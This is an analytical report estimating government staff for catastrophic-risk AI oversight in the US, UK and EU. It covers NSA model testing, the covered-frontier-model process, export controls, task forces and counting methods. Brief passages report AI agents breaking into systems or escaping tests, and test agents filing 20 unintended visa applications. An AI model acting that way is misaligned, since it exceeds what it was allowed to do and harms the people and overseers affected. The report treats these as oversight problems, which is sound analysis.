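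The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified and military networks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency has been using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and checking how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An analyst who does this learns how good the model is at hacking, but the time counts as other AI work if the purpose is espionage. The same analyst might spend the next day assessing the model for the government, which counts as direct work, and outsiders would have no record of the difference.

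### What the June 2026 orders assign

President Trump divided up much of this work in two documents. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, is mostly about hacking. It requires agencies to protect networks against AI-aided attacks and to work out which models are dangerously good at such attacks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from the same month, is mostly about getting the best AI to the military and intelligence agencies quickly. It defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, so an official with that phrase in their job title may work entirely on protecting a military chatbot from intruders.

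Horizon is an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. Its guide, *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, lists the offices likely to work on AI security but gives no headcount for most of them.

**The NSA's AI Security Center** must develop partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. These partnerships, which may include joint attack exercises, help with vetting employees and better security at data centres, are supporting work. According to Horizon, the centre also works with CAISSI on evaluations. The time it spends on evaluations is direct work.

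The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Mythos. It now has to run a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to patch first. Horizon found little public information about which office would run the clearinghouse. The department's AI Transformation Office is the easiest to find, but its formal job is mostly to manage the Treasury's own use of AI.

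The **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)** must issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It also helps write the government's test for frontier models, but in late April it did not have access to an early version of Mythos that the NSA and CAISI already had, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). An agency without the model can still play a supporting role by advising on which attacks would do the most damage.

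The executive order gives the **Energy Department** no task. The memorandum requires it to apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme, and to help plan secure computing centres and a test range. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, matter more for catastrophic risk because they have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Contractors operate the laboratories, so a count of federal employees would miss nearly all their scientists.

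The **Defense Department's** Chief Digital and AI Office leads the military's adoption of AI, which counts as other AI work. Officials elsewhere in the department review the rules on autonomous weapons, and their decisions about how far AI may control a weapon count as supporting work.

The Defense Department also has great leverage over developers as a customer, but has used it against a developer's safeguards. When Anthropic refused to relax its limits on certain military uses, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, as Defense One reports. Procurement officers in such a dispute have power over a frontier developer but aren't using it to reduce catastrophic risk.

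Because each task gets its own grade, most of these bodies need more than one line in a count.

| Body | Task | Staff | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Assessing models' hacking ability | Secret | Direct work |
| NSA | Helping developers protect their models | Secret | Supporting work |
| NSA | Using models in its own operations | Secret | Other AI work |
| Treasury | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Unknown | Supporting work |
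| Treasury | AI Transformation Office | Unknown | Other AI work |
| CISA | Preparing likely targets for AI-aided attacks | Unknown | Supporting work |
| Energy Department | Weapons scientists not assigned to AI | Unknown | Reserve capacity |
| Energy Department | Genesis Mission | Unknown | Other AI work |
| Defense Department | Rules on autonomous weapons | Unknown | Supporting work |
| Defense Department | Chief Digital and AI Office | Unknown | Other AI work |

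### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

The executive order created the category "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold. A model goes through the following steps.

1. **Three agencies write the test.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold. They had until 1 August to do so and had to consult White House offices and NIST.
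2. **The government assesses the model.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. The NSA may also assess models that nobody has submitted, and doesn't have to tell the developer.
3. **The NSA's director decides.** The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. **The developer chooses whether to give access.** If it agrees, the government can have the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

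A developer can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of designation (Breaking Defense, 2026). But designation by itself restricts nothing, and the order expressly rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence or permit. Three agencies supply the benchmark and one official makes the judgement, but none of them gains the power to stop a release. If a developer refuses access, the NSA may not be able to run the model until it is on sale, when a warning is much less useful.

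Summaries of the AI executive order can easily lead an analyst to count staff at the wrong agency. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) lists the White House science office and NIST among the bodies that would establish the evaluation process, but the order makes other agencies responsible for it and only requires them to consult NIST and the science office.

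It is hard to tell how well the process works. The White House had finished its framework by the start of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His statement shows that some testing took place, but we can't tell from it how many people did the testing.

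Critics object to the secrecy and to the concentration of authority in the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director shouldn't both set the standard and judge models against it, since nobody outside the agency would catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The assessors would then be independent of the developers but less clearly independent of the NSA, because the proposed centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A count of oversight capacity would also have to include the assessors as contractors, since they wouldn't be on federal payrolls.

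De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the tests should stay classified but wants a public threshold. Export law has long treated encryption this way, publishing limits on key length while keeping assessment methods classified. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less worried about secrecy, arguing that the point is to give the government a head start on hacking tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. Both could be right, since a published threshold needn't reveal what the NSA learns from a model. It would also let outsiders estimate how many models the agency has to assess each year, and so roughly how much work its testers have.

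### Risks outside the cyber test

The order classes a model as "covered" based only on its hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it gave expert help with making a biological virus, or chemical or nuclear weapons. In September, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use its Claude model for research that could have led to biological weapons. The order's process would not have flagged Claude for that ability.

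NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, in which President Biden had directed the Energy Department in 2024 to develop classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The department's laboratories may still run such tests, and a classified annex to NSPM-11 could have given them new tasks, but an analyst can't assume either. CAISI still has a mandate to evaluate biological capabilities.

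The test covers only part of the loss-of-control risk. It measures hacking skill, which would help a model escape from its developer's network, but not whether the model would try to escape. A model that reliably follows its instructions could get the same score as one that attacks outside systems to pass an exam.

Security agencies have also started to publish guidance on control problems. In October, NSA (2026) joined CAISSI, CISA and others in publishing ten practices for handling what they call "SI control incidents", in which AI agents do something significant in the real world that the user never intended, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into a system during a test. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The advice is voluntary, but the time spent writing it was at least supporting work, because it helps developers detect and contain agents that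 break out of a test.

The process also excludes whole groups of models. In August, the White House told major developers that it would not test open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Defense One). Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, said the vetting would cover only US developers' most advanced products. Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so 30 days of testing before release would be most valuable for these models. CAISI assesses some Chinese open-weight models, but only after they are public.

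### Experts on loan through TRAINS

No single agency has all the knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, so CAISI draws on other agencies' experts through its TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. A virologist, a weapons physicist and an intrusion specialist can each judge the model's answers in their own field while CAISI's engineers run the tests.

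The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so two of the taskforce's five other members overlap. Suppose each of the five lends three people, and the Defense Department lists the NSA's three AI experts along with its own. The five members' lists then contain 18 names but only 15 different people. If CAISSI has 25 staff of its own and counts the 15 visitors in its evaluation team, it reports 40. Adding all six lists gives 58, but only 40 different people are involved.

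Even 40 is too high as a measure of working time. If each visitor spends a fifth of the year on this work, the visitors supply 3 FTE and the total is 28 FTE. The simplest way to avoid the error is to ask CAISSI how many days visitors spent on its tests and subtract those days from the lending agencies' totals.

It's unclear how much lending still goes on. Neither of the June documents mentions TRAINS, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention the Commerce Department at all. Horizon reported in June that some evaluation work might be moving from CAISSI to the NSA, while OpenAI and others argued for keeping it in a civilian agency. If the work does move, CAISSI could become the lender, with its testers spending part of their time on the NSA's benchmark.

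### The export restrictions on Anthropic's models

The most forceful US action against a frontier model in 2026 came from outside the process described above. In June, the Commerce Department, with support from its Bureau of Industry and Security, used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. According to Horizon, the bureau had previously used such controls mostly on chips and chipmaking machines. De Mooy describes the result of the June restrictions as a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models.

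One likely reason the restriction on foreign access led to a shutdown at home is that US export law can treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, and an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a tool the agency wanted for defending networks. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

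The export bureau does badly on most of the five questions. It has no known team that tests frontier models, and CAISI, which does test them, seems to have had little influence on the decision. But the bureau had the power to act, and used it within weeks of an order that gave the NSA, the Treasury and CISA no power to block anything.

This barely shows up in a staff count. If ten officials had worked on the restrictions full time for all 19 days, they would have put in about 140 working days, or roughly 0.6 FTE. That time counts as direct work to the extent that officials imposed the restrictions because of the models' hacking ability. For the rest of the year, the power belongs in the part of the reserve that is available within a week.

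Export controls are a clumsy way to manage catastrophic risk because they apply to foreign access. They give the government no clear grounds to act against an American who misuses a model, or against a developer whose agent escapes during an internal test. Still, the export control office helped to take a model offline, and a count that included only people who test models would have missed that office.

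### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump confirmed a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four have other full-time jobs, so listing them under the Force as well as their own agencies would count them twice.

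The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", a wider scope than that of the cyber benchmark. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report hacks, breaches and similar problems.

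The Force's leaders have demanded prompt reports, but a legal duty to report was still only under consideration in mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's first case was small. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems. Anthropic wanted to stay on good terms with the White House, and the same instruction might not have worked on a company that didn't.

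According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter covers a review of AI risks and of how companies report incidents, and recommendations for a stronger federal response under existing law. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", so he has the conflict of aims found at many agencies that both promote and restrain AI. Time spent on incidents and the risk report counts as supporting work, or as direct work when officials tell a developer to fix a model. The Force's own staff is unknown and may be almost entirely on loan. Any power it has comes from its leaders' regular jobs. Ferguson, for example, can open a case through the FTC.

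The Justice Department announced a task force with a similar name on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that its members represent existing parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division, and that it incorporates the work of an AI task force announced in January. A prosecutor in the National Security Division who served on both task forces could be counted three times. Most of the new task force's work concerns fraud, foreign theft of technology and other crimes involving AI. Prosecuting someone for an AI-aided intrusion may deter other attackers, but it happens after the harm and doesn't involve examining the model.

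### Counterparts in Britain and the EU

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so its expertise and secrecy resemble the NSA's. Unlike the NSA, it leaves the testing of frontier models mainly to its partner AISI and concentrates on defending networks. Warning communications companies about Mythos, together with AISI and Ofcom, was clearly supporting work. Most of its other work protects organisations against ordinary attacks and belongs in the reserve unless AI is the reason for it.

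ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, employed a little over 100 people in the mid-2020s and publishes its staffing plans. It advises governments, helps to coordinate their response to large attacks and develops certification schemes, but it can't give orders to AI developers. EU members remain responsible for their own national security, so a count of EU bodies leaves out national agencies such as France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, which do much of the operational work. Comparing ENISA alone with the NSA or CISA would make Europe look far weaker than it is.

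### Staff losses and slow hiring

CISA lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 and is on its third acting director, according to Horizon. It had roughly 3,300 employees in early 2025, so perhaps 2,200 remain. Each would have had about 50% more work even if the agency's workload had stayed the same, and the executive order added to it. Only a small share of the remaining staff can be working on AI-aided attacks, and an old staff list would overstate that number if AI specialists were among those who left.

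The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order, has only a few dozen people and has lost some who focused on AI. CAISI has also lost staff, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. Neither source gives the number of departures.

The government's new hiring schemes had barely started by the summer. The Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for limited terms, began in December 2025 and had hired ten people by June, according to Washington Technology. NSPM-11 also calls for a national security reserve of AI experts from outside government. They would have other jobs, some presumably at the companies whose models they might have to assess. The count should exclude them until the government has signed them up and given them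 security clearance, and should then include them only as reserve capacity.

### Bounds for secret staff numbers

The NSA doesn't publish the size of its AI Security Center. If a table lists the size only as "unknown", readers can't tell whether the missing number could change the total. A table can usually give a lower and an upper bound instead.

The floor is the number of different people or posts that public records confirm at one date. Official biographies, conference programmes, press releases and professional profiles all help, provided that the analyst checks who has left. For instance, RAND's profile *Tahira Nisa Mammen* confirms one post for the two years she led the NSA's centre, which she founded in 2023. She now works at RAND, a research organisation, so including her in a 2026 floor would count someone who had left. Job advertisements don't raise the floor either.

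In October 2026 the NSA's website listed a Super Intelligence Security Center under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where Horizon had placed the AI Security Center in June. The two are almost certainly the same unit, so adding the posts listed under both names would make the minimum estimate too high.

The ceiling on a team's size is the smallest known headcount of any unit that contains it. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center's headcount, if public, would be a fair ceiling for the AI team inside it. Otherwise the analyst has to use a larger unit, and the headcount of the whole NSA would be too large to be much use. Britain's position is slightly better, because Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has published totals for GCHQ, which had about 7,000 staff at the start of the 2020s. That is still a very high ceiling for the few people in its cybersecurity centre who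 work on frontier AI.

An analyst can sometimes lower the upper limit on a secret team's size by subtracting other teams. Suppose a secret AI team is part of a division of 400 people, and public records show that three other teams in the division have at least 60 people each. The AI team can't have more than 220 people. If records also confirm 12 posts in the AI team, it has between 12 and 220 people.

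The figure should be reported as a range of 12 to 220, because no evidence about the team supports either of the usual midpoints. The ordinary average is 116, more than twice the geometric mean of about 51, which many estimators prefer for wide ranges. If a table gives a midpoint, people will quote it as an actual count.

Uncertainty about the share of time the team spends on catastrophic risk widens the range further. If the share is between 20% and 80%, the team supplies between about 2 FTE (12 × 0.2) and 176 FTE (220 × 0.8). Adding this to a known total of 50 FTE gives a range of 52 to 226, nearly all of it due to one team. It is clearer to report the 50 and list the secret team on a separate line below it.

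A headcount range would improve the estimate more than further guesswork. An official who can't disclose an exact headcount may be able to tell a congressional committee whether a team has more or fewer than 50 people. In the example, if the official said "fewer", the ceiling would fall from 220 to 49, and the upper estimate from 176 FTE to about 39.

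## Adding up the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

A weighted count is a sum over teams. For each team, multiply the headcount by the share of staff time that goes to AI oversight, then by the share of that oversight time that bears on catastrophic risk. Add up the results and subtract any time that appears twice:

weighted count = sum of (headcount × oversight share × catastrophic-risk share) − overlaps

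"Oversight" has to include supporting work, such as preparing a power company for AI-aided attacks, or the formula would miss it.

Suppose a communications regulator has 50 AI specialists who spend half their time overseeing AI, and 4% of that time goes to catastrophic risk. They supply 50 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 1 FTE, of catastrophic-risk oversight. An analyst who misread the 4% as a share of all their working time would get 2 FTE.

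Errors in the two shares multiply. If the specialists spend between 25% and 75% of their time on oversight, and between 1% and 10% of that on catastrophic risk, the team supplies between 0.125 and 3.75 FTE, a thirtyfold range even though nobody disputes the team's headcount. This uncertainty has little effect on a total that also includes a testing institute of 250 people, but it would have a large effect on the total for a government with 200 such teams.

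The analyst should subtract overlaps at the same weight used to count them. If one of the 50 specialists spends the year at a testing institute and both bodies list her, the correct subtraction from the regulator's entry is 0.02 FTE. Subtracting a full FTE would also remove the work of her 49 colleagues.

### How analysts counted biodefence

Defence against biological attack also involves many agencies, most of which do other things too. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, therefore counted programmes devoted solely to biodefence separately. These made up $835 million, or 12%, of the $6.69 billion proposed for civilian biodefence in fiscal year 2014. The other $5.86 billion was for programmes that also had other goals.

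Sell and Watson classed a programme as purely biodefence if it dealt entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians, such as BioWatch, which tries to detect biological agents early. A multi-purpose programme needed at least one major element aimed specifically at biodefence. Grants that help hospitals cope with a surge of patients counted as multi-purpose, because the surge might follow an attack or a hurricane. Sell and Watson left out general disaster programmes that didn't mention biodefence, programmes only for pandemic flu, and programmes that served only soldiers.

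The two figures resemble a narrow and a broad count, and printing both lets readers choose. But the larger figure, $6.69 billion, includes every multi-purpose programme in full. If a tenth of the multi-purpose money served biodefence, the weighted total would be only about $1.4 billion, and if half did, about $3.8 billion.

Sell and Watson pointed out that biodefence funding also appeared higher because agencies had merged some biodefence programmes with other budget lines, and the programmes could no longer be distinguished. AI staff would be overcounted in the same way if an agency merged its model testers with its network-security staff.

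The share for pure biodefence also changed for accounting reasons. It fell from about 34% of the total in 2009 to 8% in 2010, mainly because the 2009 budget included $2.175 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for medical countermeasures, which the government could spend over five years. Estimates of CAISSI's staff based on its budget have a similar but smaller problem, because it spread the loan over two years.

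Later analyses in the series were broader. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, put federal health-security funding for 2017 at $12.9 billion, including $1.7 billion (about 13%) for biosecurity against bioterrorism. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) describes an analysis that sorted nearly 200 programmes in 12 departments into five categories. General preparedness and multiple hazards, which formed one category, accounted for 56% of the $13.6 billion request. Putting each programme in a single category avoids double counting, but it doesn't show how much of the general funding helps against any one threat.

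Outsiders did this work because the government didn't. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) lists biodefence activities in 15 departments, eight other agencies and the Smithsonian Institution, compared with the nine bodies in Sell and Watson's analysis. The list includes both the Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration, so even a list of agencies can contain an overlap. The commission wanted every agency to catalogue its biodefence programmes and mark which ones supported the national strategy's requirements. A similar exercise for AI would replace many of the guesses in a weighted count with figures from people who know what their staff do.

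Weighting programmes by relevance does not measure how useful they are, even if every programme is labelled correctly. The commissioners questioned the security value of spending on environmental pathogen detection, but thought hospital preparedness was badly underfunded. Yet BioWatch, an environmental detection programme, counts in full as pure biodefence, while the hospital programme is left out of the strict total.

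### The EU's climate weights

Climate accounting goes further by giving partial credit. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced the Rio markers, which label aid projects according to whether they serve the aims of the UN's Rio conventions on the environment. The labels were qualitative, and the OECD did not intend them to produce exact figures.

The European Commission converted the markers into percentages and applied them to the EU's budget. It counted 100% of spending that it expected to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40% of spending that it expected to contribute moderately, and none of the rest. Using this method, it reported that €216 billion, or 20.1% of the EU's 2014–2020 budget, had gone to climate action, just above its target of 20%.

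*Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (European Court of Auditors, 2022) estimates that the EU's reported climate spending was too high by at least €72 billion, and that the true share of the budget was around 13%. More than 80% of the excess came from farm spending.

Several of the mistakes they found could easily occur in a staff count:

- **Inconsistent weights.** Rail projects counted at 100% under one fund, while similar projects counted at 40% under two others. At the lower weight, the first fund's €15.3 billion of rail spending would have shrunk by €9.2 billion.
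- **Weights that changed afterwards.** The Commission reassessed one infrastructure fund's projects using a newer method, and its climate contribution rose from €11 billion to €21 billion.
- **Labels that didn't match the work.** The auditors looked at 17 projects for basic services and village renewal, a category that counted at 40%. Ten were for local roads, and only two had a link to climate action.
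- **Double counting.** The figure for the European Social Fund included money from national governments, which overstated the EU's part by €1.5 billion, or 38%.
- **Plans in place of results.** Most of the figures came from planned or committed amounts, some of which the EU might never spend. Approved but vacant posts have the same effect on a headcount.

The farm payments show how a small weight can produce a large number. The Commission counted a fifth of one huge category of payments at 40%, a net weight of 8%. That added €17.5 billion to the climate total, although the auditors thought the real contribution was negligible. Counting a few per cent of a thousand AI officials could inflate a staff total in the same way.

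The method also left out harm. It assigned zero to a road that raises emissions, whereas the French government's budget reports list harmful spending separately. Officials who promote AI are also best counted on a separate line, as explained earlier.

The EU's three fixed weights are too coarse for dispersed staff. The invented regulator's 50 specialists spend 2% of their time on catastrophic risk. The EU's weights would count them as either 0 or 20 FTE, but the correct figure is 1. Fixed weights are easy to administer, but a range for each team is more accurate when most of the true shares are close to zero.

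### The three jurisdictions

The narrow count below includes everyone in units that mainly do direct work, because governments usually report whole units. The weighted count includes supporting work only where a usable figure exists.

| | Narrow count (people) | Weighted count (FTE) | Broad count (people) | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 to 80 | 12 to 72, plus unknown security staff | At least 20, upper limit unknown | 2026 |
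| United Kingdom | About 250 | 178 to 250 | At least 250, upper limit unknown | August 2025 (AISI), February 2026 (Ofcom) |
| European Union | 40 to 71 | 38 to 58 | At least 71, upper limit unknown | June to August 2026 |
| **Total** | **310 to 401** | **228 to 380, plus unknown staff** | **At least 341, upper limit unknown** | |

The American figures cover only CAISI. They leave out the NSA's testers, whose number is secret, and the officials at the Treasury, CISA and the export bureau, whose numbers are unknown. The row may therefore omit the best-informed testers of models' hacking ability.

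The British weighted count consists of AISI's 175 to 238 FTE and 3 to 12 FTE of network-security work by Ofcom's AI specialists. Including all of Ofcom's 60 or so AI specialists would raise the known part of the broad count to 310. Adding the staff that other regulators and the science department reported around 2023 would raise it to between 345 and 362, depending on who counts as an overseer. But those people may since have left or moved to AISI, so the table leaves them out.

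Europe's low narrow count includes only the AI Safety unit, and the high one adds the compliance unit. The weighted count uses part of both and leaves out the AI Office's scientific panel, which would add less than 3 FTE. The broad count omits national authorities because few have published an AI headcount. If the 27 member states had 20 to 40 people each, Europe's broad total would be between 611 and 1,151. The table excludes these totals because the 20 to 40 range is an assumption, and with no similar assumption for the United States, Europe would look much better staffed than it may be by comparison.

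The narrow and weighted totals look similar. This is weak evidence that dispersed staff contribute little, because both counts omit most of them. Supporters of the broad count could be right that many useful people work outside the dedicated bodies, but governments haven't published the figures needed to show it.

Britain has the most known staff time on catastrophic risk, even if the American and European figures are at the top of their ranges. It is unclear whether the United States or the European Union comes second. A large enough secret team could put the United States ahead of Britain.

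Reserve capacity stays outside all three totals. The times below are rough judgements.

| Jurisdiction | Reserve | Number | What they could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export-control officials | Unknown | Restrict foreign access to a model | Within a week |
| United States | Weapons scientists at Energy Department laboratories | Unknown | Judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker | Weeks, if their clearances transfer |
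| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre staff on ordinary defence | Unknown | Help likely targets resist an attack | Within a week |
| European Union | Privacy lawyers, such as those at Italy's Garante | Unknown | Halt a service in one country if it breaks privacy law | Within a week |
| European Union | National market surveillance staff | Unknown | Take a product off one national market | Unknown |

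China isn't in either table because nobody outside its government knows how many people at the CAC work on AI. The estimate of 20 to 467 FTE covers only the handling of filings, and the best-supported weighted figure for that work is zero. But listing China as zero would look like a finding that the country does nothing about catastrophic risk.

### What moves the total most

This test of the weighted count starts from a middle case, with assumed headcounts and shares of time spent on catastrophic risk. CAISSI's 40 people at 75% supply 30 FTE, AISI's 250 people at 80% supply 200, Ofcom's 60 specialists at 10% supply 6, the 40 people in the EU's safety unit at 90% supply 36, and the 30 in the compliance unit at 40% supply 12. The total is 284 FTE. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

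| Assumption | Range tried | Total (FTE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented secret US team, absent from the middle case | 12 to 220 people, at 20% to 80% | 286 to 460 | 174 |
| AISI's staff in late 2026 | 200 to 300 people | 244 to 324 | 80 |
| AISI's share of time | 70% to 95% | 259 to 322 | 63 |
| CAISSI's staff | 20 to 80 people | 269 to 314 | 45 |
| Share of time of 810 national officials in the EU | 0% to 5% | 284 to 325 | 41 |
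| CAISSI's share of time | 60% to 90% | 278 to 290 | 12 |
| EU compliance unit's share of time | 20% to 60% | 278 to 290 | 12 |
| Share of time of Ofcom's specialists | 5% to 20% | 281 to 290 | 9 |
| EU safety unit's share of time | 80% to 100% | 280 to 288 | 8 |

The secret team is the example from the section on security agencies, so its range is not an estimate of any real NSA unit's size. The example does show that one team of unknown size can matter more than all the shares an analyst might spend weeks refining.

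Among the real bodies, the age of AISI's headcount matters most. The figure was more than a year old by November 2026, and a change of a fifth in either direction would move the total by 40 FTE. A single parliamentary answer could update the figure. The compliance unit's share of time is much less certain but hardly affects the total because the unit is small.

For the United States alone, the priority is instead CAISSI's headcount. The American figure varies between 15 and 60 FTE depending on that headcount, but only between 24 and 36 depending on CAISSI's share of time.

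The figure of 810 national officials also rests on an assumption, of 30 for each EU country. These officials have no power over general-purpose models, so their share may well be zero. But at 5%, they would add more than the middle estimate for CAISSI. This is the same problem the auditors had with farm payments, so a small share for a large group needs at least as much evidence as a large share for a small group.

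Testing one assumption at a time can also understate the uncertainty in the total, because the shares may all be too high if the same optimistic analyst chose them. With every input at its low value, and AISI at 200 people, the total falls to 193 FTE.

The counting rule affects the total more than any of these inputs does. A broad count with 40 people at CAISI, 310 in Britain, 71 at the AI Office and the 810 national officials comes to 1,231, more than four times the middle weighted count.

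### When the scarcest resource sets the limit

Adding up different teams' hours can overstate AI oversight capacity, because an hour from one team often can't make up for an hour missing from another. A government may need access to a model, people who can test it and officials who can act on the result. If it needs all three for every model, the scarcest one limits how many models it can supervise.

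Suppose it takes three testers and one lawyer a year to take a model from first test to a binding decision.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 30 | 15 |
| Lawyers with power to restrict models | 2 | 5 |
| **Total staff** | **32** | **20** |
| Models the testers can handle | 10 | 5 |
| Models the lawyers can handle | 2 | 5 |
| Models that developers let it test | 8 | 5 |
| **Models it can take all the way to a decision** | **2** | **5** |

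Government A has 60% more staff but can supervise fewer than half as many models. It could supervise one more model if it hired a third lawyer, but not if it hired an eleventh group of three testers. Access to models isn't a kind of staff, so a shortage of it would not show up in any headcount.

The comparison understates Government A's capacity if developers cooperate. It can test eight models and order changes to two, but the developers of the other six might fix the problems voluntarily. If half of them did, testing would lead to action on five models, the same number as in Government B. Developers do use AISI's findings to improve their safeguards, so its work has value even without legal power. Total staff is a fair guide to capacity when developers cooperate, but the scarcest resource is a better guide when they don't, which is when governments need oversight most.

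Britain's AISI and the US CAISI have testers and access to models but can't give developers orders. The EU's AI Office can give orders, so it is more likely to be limited by a shortage of people who can run difficult tests. Forty more technical recruits would probably help the EU more than they would help Britain.

The total of 228 to 380 FTE therefore counts separate teams with different powers and information. British testers can't impose European fines, for example, and their results may never reach European lawyers. If the UK and the EU could share findings, each might supply what the other lacks, and their combined capacity could be greater than the sum suggests. Without sharing, they will duplicate some tests.

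### Comparing AI with older industries

One way to estimate how many people would be enough is to look at other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems for auditing companies. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

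They scored each industry on factors such as possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking companies' claims, the sensitivity of the information and market concentration. They then looked at who wrote the audit rules, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where the scores were high, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. For radio devices and company accounts, private auditors did most of it, and the government needed fewer than 30 people to do the rest.

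Stein and colleagues treated staff, technical skill and access to information as separate requirements, which fits the scarcest-resource argument. For staff, they estimated how many people audited companies in each industry, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by the US generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion.

| Industry | Auditing staff (FTE) | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry (FTE) |
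|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |

One paper concluded that a jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if advanced AI stayed highly risky and controlled by a few companies. The known number of American staff is well below that, though it is unknown how many more work at the NSA.

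Scaling by market size turns the nuclear cybersecurity team from the smallest in the table into the largest. For aviation, the calculation uses commercial aircraft sales, put at $63 billion. For nuclear cybersecurity, it uses sales of cybersecurity for American nuclear plants, put at only $0.36 billion, rather than the plants' revenue. Dividing by a market a hundred times larger would have cut the team's scaled figure to between 13 and 20 people.

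The nuclear staff figure also has problems. Stein and colleagues divided 108 people evenly among the unit's listed duties, which gave 12 people for each. They added the staff for three duties to get 36, which they rounded up to 40 in their main results. The three duties were the cybersecurity programme, a fitness-for-duty programme that covers matters such as drug testing, and inspections that use mock armed attacks. Counting only the 12 cybersecurity staff gives about 830 FTE for AI, while counting all 36 gives 2,500. The published ratio of 66.67 staff per billion dollars matches neither 12 nor 36 staff, but would match 24.

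The other estimates also rely on even splits and proxies. For medical devices, Stein and colleagues started with the 1,887 people in the relevant part of the FDA and assumed that the product evaluation office's share of all staff matched its share of senior managers. The resulting figure of 1,200 auditors is a reasonable approximation rather than a headcount.

Stein and colleagues describe the staffing estimates as a first, simplistic attempt. They acknowledge that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs, and that the number depends on the jurisdiction. They describe how governments audit in their cases but didn't measure whether the audits work. If AI revenue reached $100 billion, every figure in the last column would quadruple under this method, even if the number of dangerous models stayed the same.

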